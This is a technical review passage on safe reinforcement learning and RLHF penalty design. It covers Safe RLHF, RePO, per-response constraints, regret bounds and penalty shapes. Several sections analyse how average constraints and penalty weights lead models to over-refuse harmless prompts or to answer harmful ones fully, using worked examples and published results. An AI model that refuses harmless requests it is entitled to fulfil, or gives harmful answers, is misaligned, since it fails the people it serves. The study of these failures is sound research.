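The running total is still necessary, because at the limit Δ and ∂ are both zero and nothing else can keep λ positive. *Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) notes that the total grows very quickly if the limit is tight and the starting policy is unsafe, conditions that fit a chatbot before safety training fairly well. The paper replaces the total with a weighted average that gives older violations progressively less weight. But that average can stay positive only if violations continue, so this fix should leave a small permanent violation whenever the limit binds.

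Stooke and colleagues tested their method on simulated robots that had to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. The proportional term damped the swings in unsafe behavior and kept reward high over a wide range of settings. Making the ordinary update faster also removed the swings, but it reduced reward, apparently because λ kept jumping between extremes.

Later comparisons are less favourable. *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared the two with the best fixed weight from a set of 25 and found that no method was consistently best. These are two of their tasks, in which a simple robot runs in circles or travels to a series of goals:

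| Task and cost limit | Result | Best fixed weight | Ordinary update | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle, limit 25 | Reward | 45.2 | 41.8 | 46.1 |
| | Cost | 4.8 | 19.9 | 23.4 |
| Goal, limit 10 | Reward | 5.8 | 6.6 | 22.3 |
| | Cost | 8.5 | 9.1 | 27.5 |

On Circle, the fixed weight left four fifths of the allowance unused. PID control used nearly all of it but earned only 2% more reward, so a large safety margin does not always reduce reward much. On Goal, PID control earned far more reward by exceeding the limit almost threefold. Poor tuning could explain that failure, since Spoor and colleagues used small constants and no derivative term. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the paper on the benchmark suite they used, warns that λ oscillates if the proportional constant is too large and reacts too slowly if it is too small.

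### Safe RLHF

Safe RLHF brought the Lagrangian method to language models. The update for λ depends on whether the mean cost is above or below the limit, so Dai and colleagues needed a cost whose zero point separated safe responses from unsafe ones. Harmlessness rankings alone did not provide this. A model trained only on them matched the crowdworkers' safe and unsafe labels just 55.4% of the time.

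They therefore added a second term to the cost model's training loss. This term compares each response with an imaginary one exactly on the boundary, whose cost is zero. Unsafe responses should score above zero and safe ones below. In the first round, the cost model trained this way classified 95.6% of responses correctly.

The update for λ works on a logarithmic scale:

ln λ ← ln λ + α × λ × (J_C − d)

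This lets λ approach zero but never reach it, and makes λ change slowly when it is small. With the first round's learning rate of 0.01 and a steady safety margin of 5, λ would take about 20 updates to fall from 1 to 0.5, then about 160 more to reach 0.1. A model well within the limit therefore keeps getting a small reward for extra margin. Dai and colleagues also estimated J_C with a moving average, which smooths out noise but delays λ's response.

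The researchers trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds, collecting new human judgements and training new reward and cost models each time. Before the second and third rounds, they also searched for prompts that could still provoke harmful answers and added them to the training data. The limit on the mean cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. By complementary slackness, the final model would have a mean cost of −3 when the limit binds, which is well inside the safe region. Some of the caution comes from the developers' choice of limit rather than from the penalty's shape.

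Human reviewers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% after the third round. They also rated the final model much higher for helpfulness, by 364 points on the Elo scale used to rank chess players. But the data, the cost model and the limit all changed between rounds, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to the adjusting weight. The test prompts also focused on safety, so these results don't show how often the model refused harmless requests.

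The comparison with seven fixed weights is more informative. Even the best-balanced weights, 1 and 2, did worse than Safe RLHF. Dai and colleagues attribute this to Safe RLHF's adjusting weight, which shrinks once the model is safe enough and so prevents over-optimizing for harmlessness.

This is plausible, but a fixed weight equal to λ* should have the same optimum as an adjusting one, at least in a convex problem. One possible explanation is that the best weight fell between the tested values. Another is that real training stops before it reaches an optimum, so a changing weight can lead to a different model.

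The KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, may also have differed between Safe RLHF and the fixed-weight runs. Safe RLHF includes this penalty in both the reward and the cost, so its strength relative to reward − λ × cost is β(1 + λ). If the fixed-weight runs used an ordinary KL penalty, with strength β, their models could drift further.

### Is Safe RLHF stable?

The main theoretical objection to Safe RLHF is that its guarantees apply to an average over all of training, while developers release the final model. Pandit and colleagues add that averaging a large model's parameters is not a practical solution, which is part of their case for a fixed penalty weight.

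Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, illustrate the problem with a model that chooses between two responses, one more rewarding and one safer. The limit allows it to choose the more rewarding one at most 30% of the time. The starting model already does so exactly 30% of the time, which is optimal, but with the paper's step sizes the standard updates still fail to converge.

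Li and colleagues' solution is to predict the next update from the last two. For λ, they replace the current violation g_t with 2g_t − g_{t−1}, which adds the latest change in the violation to the current violation. Sohrabi and colleagues had shown that an update of this form is a special case of proportional-integral control, so it is closely related to Stooke and colleagues' idea. However, Li and colleagues apply it to the logarithm of λ and also modify the policy update.

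Li and colleagues then trained Alpaca-7B with Safe RLHF's reward and cost models. The standard method ended with worse safety, while theirs satisfied the limit and earned more reward. But they chose large step sizes to make the standard method unstable. Their learning rate for the language model was about 5 times that of Safe RLHF, and their step size for λ was 12 to 50 times as large. The experiment therefore shows that Safe RLHF can become unstable, but it doesn't show that the original training runs did.

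Other researchers have changed the problem instead. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, HC-RLHF replaces the limit on the mean with a high-confidence safety guarantee, and SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning.

In robotics, some methods train a neural network to give each state its own penalty weight, λ. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that instability is a widely recognised problem even with a single λ, and that these networks make it worse. They can also penalise safe states too heavily when those states are close to hazards, because the network generalises from the hazardous states to the safe ones. If a chatbot were trained with a separate weight for each prompt, the penalties might likewise be too heavy on harmless questions that resemble dangerous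 ones.

### Weights that can only rise

A penalty weight that falls too slowly causes temporary over-caution. In some hinge-based methods, the weight never falls. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints*, multiply a hinge-based penalty by 1/μ and reduce μ after every round of training, so the weight rises each time. The weight also never falls in RePO, Peng and colleagues' method for language models.

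With exact measurements, this is harmless in theory, because a hinge gives the same solution at any weight above a threshold. But noise can push a one-way weight far past that threshold. Suppose a model's true mean cost is exactly at the limit, and each measurement is 1 too high half the time and 1 too low the other half. With a learning rate of 0.1, the ordinary update adds 0.1 to the weight λ about as often as it subtracts 0.1. An update that responds only to violations adds 0.1 half the time and never subtracts, so λ rises by about 50 over 1,000 steps. In the earlier example of a per-response hinge with noisy costs, a weight above 7 was enough to make refusal the best response.

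Smoothing the hinge creates a second problem. Gao and colleagues warn that excessive penalties make a policy conservative, and in theory their penalty is zero within the limit. In practice, they replace the hinge with the smooth function log(1 + e^x), where x is the estimated violation, so the penalty keeps falling slightly as the safety margin grows. At a margin of 3, the slope is about 0.05, which hardly matters at a weight of 1. At a weight of 20, the model gains about 0.95 points per extra unit of margin, almost as much as under a linear penalty with a weight of 1. A ceiling on the weight, like the one Ding and colleagues use, would reduce both problems as long as it was high enough to enforce the limit.

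## Averages that let very safe answers offset unsafe ones

Developers can apply a hinge penalty to the harm score of each response or to the average score of many responses. If they average first, a very safe answer to one prompt can offset a harmful answer to another. A model can then stay within its limit while refusing harmless questions and answering harmful ones.

### Inside and outside the average

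Peng and colleagues give an example with two prompts and a limit of zero. The model's response to one prompt has a cost of −10, and its response to the other has a cost of +5. Writing E for the average, the two possible hinges are:

- hinge outside the average: max(0, E[C]) = max(0, −2.5) = 0
- hinge inside the average: E[max(0, C)] = (0 + 5)/2 = 2.5

The outside hinge gives no penalty, although half of the responses are unsafe. Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation".

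Let V be the mean violation over all responses, counting responses within the limit as zero, and let M be the mean safety margin, counting responses over the limit as zero. The mean cost exceeds the limit by V − M, so the outside hinge gives a penalty of max(0, V − M), while the inside hinge gives a penalty of V. The outside hinge's penalty is therefore smaller by min(V, M), which is the amount of violation that the safety margins cancel. The two penalties are equal only if no response is over the limit or no response is under it.

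CS-RLHF applies its outside hinge to averages over small batches, so fewer responses can offset each other. With a batch of one response, the two hinges would be identical.

The average also depends on which prompts the developers include. Peng and colleagues assembled three sets of training prompts. The same model, Alpaca-7B, had a mean cost above zero on the first set, near zero on the second and below zero on the third. Even on the third set, nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Adding easy prompts can bring a model's average cost within the limit without making any response safer.

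### Refusing the wrong prompt

In the −10 and +5 example, the very safe response might be a perfectly good one. But an average constraint can also give a model a reason to refuse a harmless prompt. Suppose a model has two options for each of two prompts, with these invented scores:

| Prompt | Response | Helpfulness | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Answer | 4 | −1 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 1 | −9 |
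| Harmful | Full answer | 10 | +6 |
| Harmful | Safe answer | 2 | −2 |

If the model answers both prompts in full, its mean cost is 2.5, which is over the limit of zero. It can fix this by giving the safe answer to the harmful prompt or by refusing the harmless one. Either change lowers the mean cost to −1.5, but the safe answer loses 8 points of helpfulness and the refusal loses only 3. The best policy under the average constraint is therefore to refuse the harmless prompt and answer the harmful one in full. If the model can randomise, it needs to refuse the harmless prompt only 62.5% of the time, but it still always gives the harmful answer.

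An average constraint favours reducing cost wherever that loses the least helpfulness. In the example, removing a unit of cost loses 3/8 of a point of helpfulness on the harmless prompt and a full point on the harmful one. If people valued the harmless answer more, at 12 points of helpfulness, refusing the harmless prompt would lose 11 points, and the model would do better to make its response to the harmful prompt safer.

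When the hinge is applied to each answer before averaging, the refusal no longer has this advantage. On the harmless prompt, the ordinary answer scores 4 and the refusal scores 1, whatever the weight λ. On the harmful prompt, the full answer scores 10 − 6λ, so the safe answer scores higher whenever λ is above 4/3.

### RePO

Peng and colleagues put the hinge inside the average in Rectified Policy Optimization, or RePO, which they published at NeurIPS 2025, a major machine learning conference. Each training step has four parts:

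1. The model responds to a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the responses.
2. The algorithm sorts the responses into safe ones, with a cost of zero or less, and unsafe ones.
3. For safe responses, the update increases reward only. For unsafe responses, it increases (reward − λ × cost)/(1 + λ).
4. The weight λ rises in proportion to the mean violation in the batch, up to a fixed maximum.

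Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the updates from growing with the weight λ, but it also makes reward count for less on unsafe responses. For Alpaca-7B, the maximum λ was 15. At that value, reward counts one sixteenth as much on an unsafe response as on a safe one.

The experiments compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses without reinforcement learning. The first three measures in the table come from the reward and cost models, using test prompts from the Safe RLHF dataset. The last column is the share of responses that GPT-4o rated safe on about 500 prompts, most from other datasets.

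| Starting model | Method | Change in helpfulness | Mean cost | Within limit | Rated safe by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | +6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | – | +7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
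| | SACPO | +2.90 | +4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B is an example of safety compensation. Its mean cost is far below zero, but more than 9% of its responses still exceed the limit. RePO cuts that share to about 4% and also increases helpfulness.

RePO probably has the lower mean cost, despite its hinge, partly because most of the test prompts invite harm, and the easiest safe response to such a prompt is a refusal that falls well within the limit. Making an unsafe response safe can therefore lower its cost by much more than the amount by which it exceeded the limit. RePO's share of responses within the limit was 5.5 percentage points higher than Safe RLHF's. If each of these additional responses had moved from a cost of +5 to −15, the mean would have fallen by 1.1, which is most of the 1.35 gap.

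Another possible reason is how RePO calculates its updates. For an unsafe response, it uses the advantage instead of the raw cost. The advantage is roughly the response's cost minus the cost that a second network predicts for that prompt, and this network learns from safe responses too. Suppose it predicts a cost of −13 because the model usually refuses, but the model gives a response with a cost of +1. The violation is 1, but the advantage is about 14. As the model becomes safer, the penalty therefore starts to act like a hinge with a step at the limit, where even a slight violation draws a large penalty. If the model can't control its cost precisely, this favors staying well below the limit.

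### What RePO's experiments leave out

Peng and colleagues define safety compensation as making some responses too restrictive while others remain unsafe, but they test only for the unsafe ones. Besides the Safe RLHF prompts, their test sets cover hate speech, malicious instructions, controversial topics and misleading questions about physical safety. None of these tests measures how often a model refuses harmless requests.

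The gain in helpfulness doesn't settle the question either, because it was measured with the same reward model that RePO trained on, and a refusal can earn reward for being long or polite. In one published example, someone asks for a baseball player's home address. The Safe RLHF model declines in one sentence, while RePO's refusal is over 100 words long and suggests following the player on social media.

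The Alpaca-7B results in the table compare models from different training runs with different settings, because Peng and colleagues downloaded the Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had released. Peng and colleagues also call their comparison with Safe RLHF an ablation study, which changes one component to measure its effect, but that description is wrong for these results.

For Llama 3.2-3B, Peng and colleagues trained the Safe RLHF baseline themselves, using the same prompts and the same reward and cost models. But they gave RePO a learning rate 2.5 times as high, so the Safe RLHF model may have learned less. They also kept λ at 1 or above, so Safe RLHF always rewarded extra safety margin.

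RePO lost part of its lead against this baseline. On 100 prompts from the Safe RLHF dataset, GPT-4o preferred RePO's response and the baseline's equally often, 42% of the time each. Against the released model, RePO had won 63% to 18% on the same kind of prompts. RePO was still rated safe more often than the new baseline, 86% of the time versus 73%.

Their best evidence comes from additional runs that trained Alpaca-7B with both methods on the three sets of prompts described above, using five random seeds. By the end, about a third of the 128 responses in each batch were still unsafe under Safe RLHF, compared with only a few under RePO. On the prompts where the mean cost started below zero, Safe RLHF did not improve safety further. The theory predicts this, because nothing pushes Safe RLHF's weight up once the mean is within the limit. A fully controlled test would also use the same rule for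 the weight in both methods.

### A separate limit for each prompt

Hounie, Boero and Ribeiro (2026), in *Every Sample Counts*, come closer to isolating the effect of averaging, and they set limits on over-refusal as well as on harm. They start with a Llama-7B model that follows instructions and refuses none of their harmful test prompts. They then fine-tune it to stay as close as possible to its original behaviour on ordinary instructions, as measured by KL divergence, subject to two constraints:

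- On each unsafe prompt, the probability of a standard refusal must be above a threshold.
- On each safe prompt, the probability of a standard refusal must be below another threshold.

The experiment bases its cost on the probability of a refusal, so it doesn't need a cost model. Hounie and colleagues compare three ways of enforcing the constraints: a penalty with a fixed weight, an average constraint whose single weight adjusts during training, and a per-response constraint that gives each training example its own weight, λ_i.

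For the per-response constraint, they use an augmented Lagrangian. Let v be the amount by which an example exceeds its threshold, so v is negative if the example has a safety margin. The penalty is:

α × max(0, v + λ_i/(2α))² − λ_i²/(4α)

Here α is a fixed constant. If λ_i is zero, this is a squared hinge. If λ_i is positive, the squared hinge starts before the limit, at a margin of λ_i/(2α). The slope at the limit is λ_i, the same as for a linear penalty, so the method can enforce the limit exactly, which an ordinary squared hinge cannot. As the margin grows, the slope shrinks to zero and the total reward for extra margin never exceeds λ_i²/(4α), so the augmented Lagrangian is a capped incentive.

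The cap was tight in the safety experiments, where α was 1,000. An example with a weight of 20 would add no further reward once its margin reached 0.01. Because each example's weight adjusts separately, extra margin on easy examples can't offset shortfalls on hard ones.

The published settings list the same α for the average constraint as for the per-response constraints, so the main difference between these two methods is whether averaging comes before the penalty. Hounie and colleagues found that the worst 5% of violations on test examples averaged 0.32 with the fixed penalty, 0.31 with the average constraint and 0.09 with per-response constraints. The KL divergence from the starting model was 1.9, 0.38 and 0.19 respectively. The per-response constraints reduced the worst violations most and changed the model's ordinary behaviour least.

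They also varied the strictness of the average constraint. In the following results, GPT-5.1 compared each model's answers to ordinary instructions with those of the starting model, so a 50% win rate means no loss. The "Relaxed" version lets individual examples exceed their thresholds but penalizes the excess.

| Method | Refusals of harmful prompts | Win rate on ordinary instructions | KL divergence |
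|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| Average constraint, loose | 39.7% | 49.6% | 0.34 |
| Average constraint, medium | 70.0% | 44.2% | 0.41 |
| Average constraint, strict | 100% | 41.2% | 0.17 |
| Per-response constraints | 99.8% | 45.0% | 0.15 |
| Per-response constraints, relaxed | 73.0% | 46.8% | 0.10 |

At almost the same refusal rate, the per-response constraints lowered the win rate by 5 percentage points and the strict average constraint lowered it by almost 9. The average constraint is also very sensitive to its threshold. The loose setting requires a typical probability of about 0.73 for each token (word or part of a word) of the refusal, and the strict setting requires about 0.79. Moving from the loose setting to the strict one raised the refusal rate from 40% to 100%.

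Hounie and colleagues attribute the larger loss under the average constraint to a much larger KL divergence from the starting model, but their figures conflict. The divergence for the strict average constraint is 5 in one table and 0.17 in another, close to the 0.15 for per-response constraints. If 0.17 is right, divergence can't explain the larger loss.

Over-refusal can't be confirmed as the explanation either, because the paper reports the probability of a refusal on safe prompts but not how often the models refused them. With the fixed penalty, which weighted safe and unsafe prompts equally, refusals became even less likely than the threshold required on safe prompts but remained too unlikely on unsafe ones. The excess margin therefore came from avoiding over-refusal, so a poorly balanced penalty can make a model too permissive as well as too cautious.

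### Would a stricter average work?

A developer could respond to safety compensation by tightening the average limit until the worst responses become safe. Hounie and colleagues tested this on a model that ranks search results. The training objective favoured short passages, but the correct passage had to outscore each of nine wrong ones by at least a set amount.

As the required average gap rose from 50 to 100, the mean safety margin grew from 59 to 155. The worst 5% of violations didn't shrink, averaging 112 at the loosest setting and 145 at the strictest. The model was increasing its margin on easy searches while still failing on hard ones. The correct passage appeared in the top three 62% to 81% of the time with the average constraint, compared with 88% to 90% under per-response constraints.

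In Hounie and colleagues' experiments, raising the weight of a fixed penalty from 1 to 10 cut the mean of the worst 5% from 112 to 21. This contradicts their conclusion that a larger fixed penalty doesn't reduce large violations. With the heavier penalty, however, the model did worse at its main objective, favouring short passages.

An experiment on tool use shows a similar imbalance between kinds of request. A small Llama model had to decide whether to call a tool, ask a follow-up question or say that it couldn't help. Each score combines how often the model was right when it chose a response with how often it chose that response when it should have. With the average constraint, the model scored 87 for saying it couldn't help but only 60 for follow-up questions. With per-response constraints, it scored 79 and 77. The score of 60 varied a lot between runs, but a second model showed a smaller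 gap in the same direction.

If someone labels a harmless prompt as unsafe, a per-response constraint requires the model to refuse it, and the weight for that example keeps rising until the model does. An average constraint can still be met despite the mistake. The relaxed version of the per-response constraint adds a term that shrinks each weight, so that an impossible or mislabelled example can't dominate training. However, the experiments didn't test it on many bad labels, because Hounie and colleagues kept only prompts on which all annotators agreed.

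Enforcing a limit on every training prompt also doesn't guarantee that the limit will hold on new prompts. Hounie and colleagues first trained on a different safety dataset, where per-response constraints changed the model's behaviour on training examples but barely changed it on test examples. They then switched to the dataset used for the results above.

### Safe episodes that offset unsafe ones

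The same cancellation can happen over time. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries out its current policy for an episode, then updates it. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that the usual guarantees for Lagrangian methods let a very cautious episode offset an unsafe one.

These guarantees are bounds on regret, the total amount by which the agent falls short over K episodes. If π_k is the policy in episode k, there are two ways to add up its violations:

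- weak violation: the sum of J_C(π_k) − d
- strong violation: the sum of max(0, J_C(π_k) − d)

Weak and strong regret for reward differ in the same way. Weak regret adds up the difference between the best safe policy's reward and the agent's across all episodes, so episodes where the agent earned more by being unsafe offset those where it earned less. Strong regret counts only the episodes where the agent earned less.

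Suppose the cost limit is 0 and the best safe policy has a helpfulness of 8 and a cost of 0. An agent alternates between a reckless policy, with a helpfulness of 12 and a cost of +4, and a timid one, with a helpfulness of 4 and a cost of −4. After 100 episodes, its weak regret and weak violation are both zero because the two policies offset each other. Its strong regret and strong violation are both 200. A strong bound therefore limits over-caution as well as harm, because reckless episodes can't make up for the helpfulness lost in timid ones.

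Müller and colleagues saw these swings when they simulated a small random problem in which reward conflicted with safety. The standard method kept violating the constraint indefinitely, and changing its learning rate made the swings faster or slower but no smaller.

An earlier algorithm achieved a strong bound by solving large linear programs, which is slow for big problems. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) obtains a strong bound with an augmented Lagrangian instead. The algorithm's strong regret and violation grow in proportion to √K, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. The agent must start with a policy known to be safe and a lower bound on that policy's safety margin, and must use the policy for a while to learn about its environment.

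A bound like this limits the number of unsafe episodes. If the strong violation is at most √K, at most √K/ε episodes can exceed the limit by ε or more. With a million episodes and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 episodes, or 1% of the total, if we ignore the constants. With only a bound on weak violation, as many as half of the episodes could be unsafe.

The 2024 algorithm from Müller and colleagues damps the swings without needing a known safe policy. It rewards the agent for keeping its choices varied and shrinks λ slightly at every update. But they prove only that strong regret and violation grow no faster than about K^0.93. Even with all constants set to 1, that bound wouldn't guarantee that even one episode is within 0.1 of the limit until the agent had completed more than 100 trillion episodes. In their simulations, the method did much better than the bound suggests.

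In *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) reduced the growth to √K by turning the penalty on and off. They set λ to zero if the estimated cost of the current policy is within the limit, and to (L + 1)/ρ otherwise, where L is the highest possible reward in an episode and ρ is the largest margin by which any policy can satisfy the constraints.

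Switching the weight this way turns a linear penalty into a hinge on the expected cost of each episode. The weight is high enough for the exact penalty theorem, at least with a single constraint, because the correct weight λ* can't exceed L/ρ. However, the method requires ρ in advance, and the proof applies to problems with finitely many states and actions rather than to neural networks.

Strong bounds matter most when training itself can do damage, as with a robot that learns in the real world. A chatbot's harmful answers during training usually reach nobody, and developers can choose which version to release. Strong bounds also don't prevent safe answers from offsetting unsafe ones within an episode, because J_C is an average. If a chatbot's answers to the two prompts described at the start had costs of −10 and +5 in every episode, its strong violation would be zero.

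## Behaviour close to the limit

A hinge penalty gives a model no incentive to leave a margin below the limit. If responses with slightly higher cost are slightly more helpful, the best policy keeps cost exactly at the limit. This does no harm if the model controls its cost precisely and the cost model is accurate. Otherwise, some responses exceed the limit.

### A hinge under noise

Suppose a model can choose its mean cost m, measured relative to the limit, but individual responses scatter around that mean in a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with standard deviation σ. Helpfulness rises by h points per unit of mean cost, and the hinge applies to each response. Apart from a constant, the expected score is:

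h·m − λ·E[max(0, m + σZ)]

Here Z is a random number from the standard Gaussian distribution. A small rise in m adds the same amount to the violation of every response already over the limit and changes nothing for the rest. The slope of the expected hinge is therefore the share of responses over the limit, Φ(m/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that Z is below z. At the optimum, the gain in helpfulness equals the extra penalty:

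h = λ·Φ(m/σ), so m = σ·Φ⁻¹(h/λ)

The share of responses over the limit is exactly h/λ, however large the noise is.

| Weight λ | Safety margin of the mean | Responses over the limit | Mean violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2h | 0 | 50% | 0.40σ |
| 10h | 1.28σ | 10% | 0.047σ |
| 100h | 2.33σ | 1% | 0.003σ |

When costs are noisy, a hinge creates a safety margin if its weight exceeds 2h. Between h and 2h, the mean settles above the limit, and below h the penalty is too weak to stop it from rising. The margin grows slowly at high weights. Even a weight of 10,000h produces a margin of only 3.72σ, so setting the weight too high makes the model only moderately more cautious. The violation rate of h/λ doesn't depend on the Gaussian shape, though the size of the margin does.

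Under a linear penalty, the noise averages out and the expected score is (h − λ)m. The model raises its cost as far as it can if λ is below h and lowers it as far as it can if λ is above h, so no weight produces a moderate margin. If helpfulness follows a curve, as in the earlier chatbot example, a linear penalty can have an optimum in between, but its position doesn't depend on σ, so the model is no more careful when its costs are harder to control.

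The hinge loses most of this protection if it applies to an average over responses. The mean of 64 responses has one eighth as much noise as a single response, so at a weight of 10h the margin shrinks to 0.16σ and 44% of responses exceed the limit. Noisy averages also distort the updates. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* notes that both plain and squared hinges generally need separate estimates of the constraint's value and slope, and that the mismatch between these estimates introduces bias. Other methods reduce this bias with extra samples or momentum, which carries over information from earlier updates.

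### Paying for a small margin

Hazra and colleagues prefer a capped incentive, which builds a margin into the penalty. Their method, IP3O, replaces the hinge in P3O with the CELU function. If x is the mean cost minus the limit, CELU equals x above the limit and α(e^(x/α) − 1) below it. The constant α caps the incentive, because CELU never falls below −α. The table compares four penalties, using α = 0.5 for the last two and a slope of 0.1 for Leaky ReLU. Each slope is the marginal reward for extra safety margin, per unit of penalty weight.

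| Penalty | Slope just inside the limit | Slope at a margin of 0.5 | Slope at a margin of 2 | Largest total reward for margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU (hinge) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Unlimited |
| ELU | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.5 |
| CELU | 1 | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.5 |

Leaky ReLU is a linear penalty with a lower rate below the limit, so it still rewards extreme caution. ELU and CELU both cap that reward at the same level, but ELU's slope jumps at the limit unless α is 1. CELU's slope at the limit is 1 from either side for any α, which is why Hazra and colleagues chose it. As α shrinks towards zero, CELU approaches the hinge.

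### The equivalence theorem

Hazra and colleagues state that IP3O has the same solutions as the original constrained problem whenever its weight λ is at least λ*, the rate at which reward rises as the limit loosens. This is wrong if λ is greater than λ* and the policy can move slightly inside the limit. Starting from the limit, one more unit of margin loses about λ* points of reward and earns about λ points of incentive, so the policy moves inwards. It stops when the two rates are equal:

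λ·e^(x/α) = λ*, so x = −α·ln(λ/λ*)

The margin is therefore α·ln(λ/λ*), or somewhat less if each extra unit of margin reduces reward by more than the last. In the earlier chatbot example, the limit is 0, λ* = 1, and mean helpfulness at mean cost c is 8 + c − c²/20. With IP3O's published weight of 20 and α = 0.5, the mean cost settles at −1.43 and mean helpfulness falls from 8 to 6.5.

The mistake is in the proof of Lemma 4, which requires λ·CELU(x) ≥ λ*·x for every x below zero. The proof relies on CELU never falling below −α, which isn't enough to establish the inequality. Just inside the limit, CELU(x) is almost equal to x, and because x is negative, λx is lower than λ*x. With the numbers above, the inequality fails at every margin up to about 10.

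The other half of the proof still shows that IP3O's ideal solution stays within the limit when λ is greater than λ*, but the claim that this solution earns as much reward as possible fails. Hazra and colleagues partly concede this in their supplement, writing that the cost keeps affecting updates inside the limit, which restricts the reward. They also bound the lost reward, but the bound relies on a cutoff that switches off the incentive at a certain margin. They left the cutoff out of their experiments, and without it the bound is infinite.

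Because of the cap, no policy can earn more than λα points for its margin, and the best permitted policy incurs no penalty. IP3O's ideal solution can therefore give up at most λα points of reward, which is 10 in this example. A linear penalty has no such bound unless something else limits the margin.

### Experiments that vary the shape

Hazra and colleagues tested IP3O on 12 simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 25. They set α to 0.5 for running, 0.1 for navigation and 1 for a third group that included circling and reaching. If λ* is 1, the formula predicts margins of 1.5, 0.3 and 3 respectively, all small compared with the limit.

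IP3O earned more reward than P3O in the running tasks while staying within the limit. In the third group, it had the fewest violations overall but gave up some reward. In navigation, where α was smallest, it earned much more reward on some tasks but often exceeded the limit.

Hazra and colleagues didn't compare penalty shapes directly, but they varied α on two running tasks. Reducing it from 0.5 to 0.1 raised reward and caused frequent violations, while raising it above 0.5 didn't improve safety much. Because a smaller α makes CELU more like a hinge, this is indirect evidence that a hinge leaves too little margin. Their comparison with P3O also comes close to testing shape, but they chose α separately for each group of tasks and didn't list P3O's settings.

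Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, compared two penalties more directly. They trained a humanoid robot with limits on its joints' acceleration, velocity and torque, and on how fast its commands could change. Each penalty was a chance of ending the episode, which forfeits all later reward. In the first, the chance was zero up to the limit, then jumped to 25% for the lower body or 50% for the upper body and rose with the size of the violation. In the second, it started to rise at 70% of the limit and reached the same 25% or 50% at the limit.

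The early penalty made the robot's movements gentler. The average rate of change in commands fell from 0.83 to 0.65 radians per second in the upper body and from 5.99 to 5.02 in the lower body. But Panchal and colleagues don't report how often the version without the early penalty exceeded its limits, so the comparison doesn't show that the early penalty prevented violations. They do report violations for different starting points:

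| Penalty starts at | Time over upper-body acceleration limit | Time over upper-body command limit | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of limit | 0.16% | 0.18% | 37.2 |
| 70% of limit | 0.10% | 0.12% | 35.0 |
| 50% of limit | 3.50% | 4.02% | 27.5 |

Starting at 70% instead of 90% cut these violations by about a third and reward by 6%. Starting at 50% caused training to collapse, which made both much worse. Panchal and colleagues attribute the collapse to the chance of termination rising too early. A larger buffer can make a robot less safe if it stops the robot from learning the task.

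A developer can also reduce violations by penalising them more heavily, without rewarding extra safety. *CSPO* does this by adding a squared hinge penalty to PPO-Lagrangian. On nine robot tasks with a cost limit of 25, PPO-Lagrangian's final cost exceeded the limit on four, while CSPO's exceeded it on none. CSPO also earned more reward on eight tasks, though the uncertainty ranges overlap on several. These costs are averages, so individual episodes may still have exceeded 25.

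### Log barriers

A log barrier rewards safety margin at every distance from the limit, but most steeply near it. Liu, Ding and Liu (2019), in *IPO*, add this term to the reward:

ln(d − J_C)/t

The barrier term falls to minus infinity as the margin between the mean cost J_C and the limit d shrinks to zero, and the constant t controls how sharply it falls. The slope of the barrier is 1/(t × margin). At the optimum, this slope equals λ*, the extra reward from allowing one more unit of cost, so the margin is about 1/(tλ*). With λ* = 1 and t = 20, the margin is about 0.05. For a convex problem, Liu and colleagues also prove that the barrier reduces reward by at most 1/t per constraint.

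When extra cost brings little reward, λ* is small and the barrier produces a large margin. In one experiment, a simulated robot collected apples and was allowed to pick up one bomb on average. It picked up about 0.25 bombs with IPO and about 1 with CPO, another constrained method. Each method earned nearly as much reward as the unconstrained algorithm it was based on, so avoiding bombs sacrificed almost no reward. A hinge would still have given the robot no reason to avoid them below the limit. IPO and CPO use different optimisers, so the barrier may not explain the whole difference.

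A barrier on the mean doesn't keep individual responses under the limit. In the noisy example with h = 1, σ = 1 and t = 20, the mean is 0.05 below the limit, but 48% of responses are over it. Applying the barrier to each response wouldn't work either, because the logarithm is undefined for any response over the limit.

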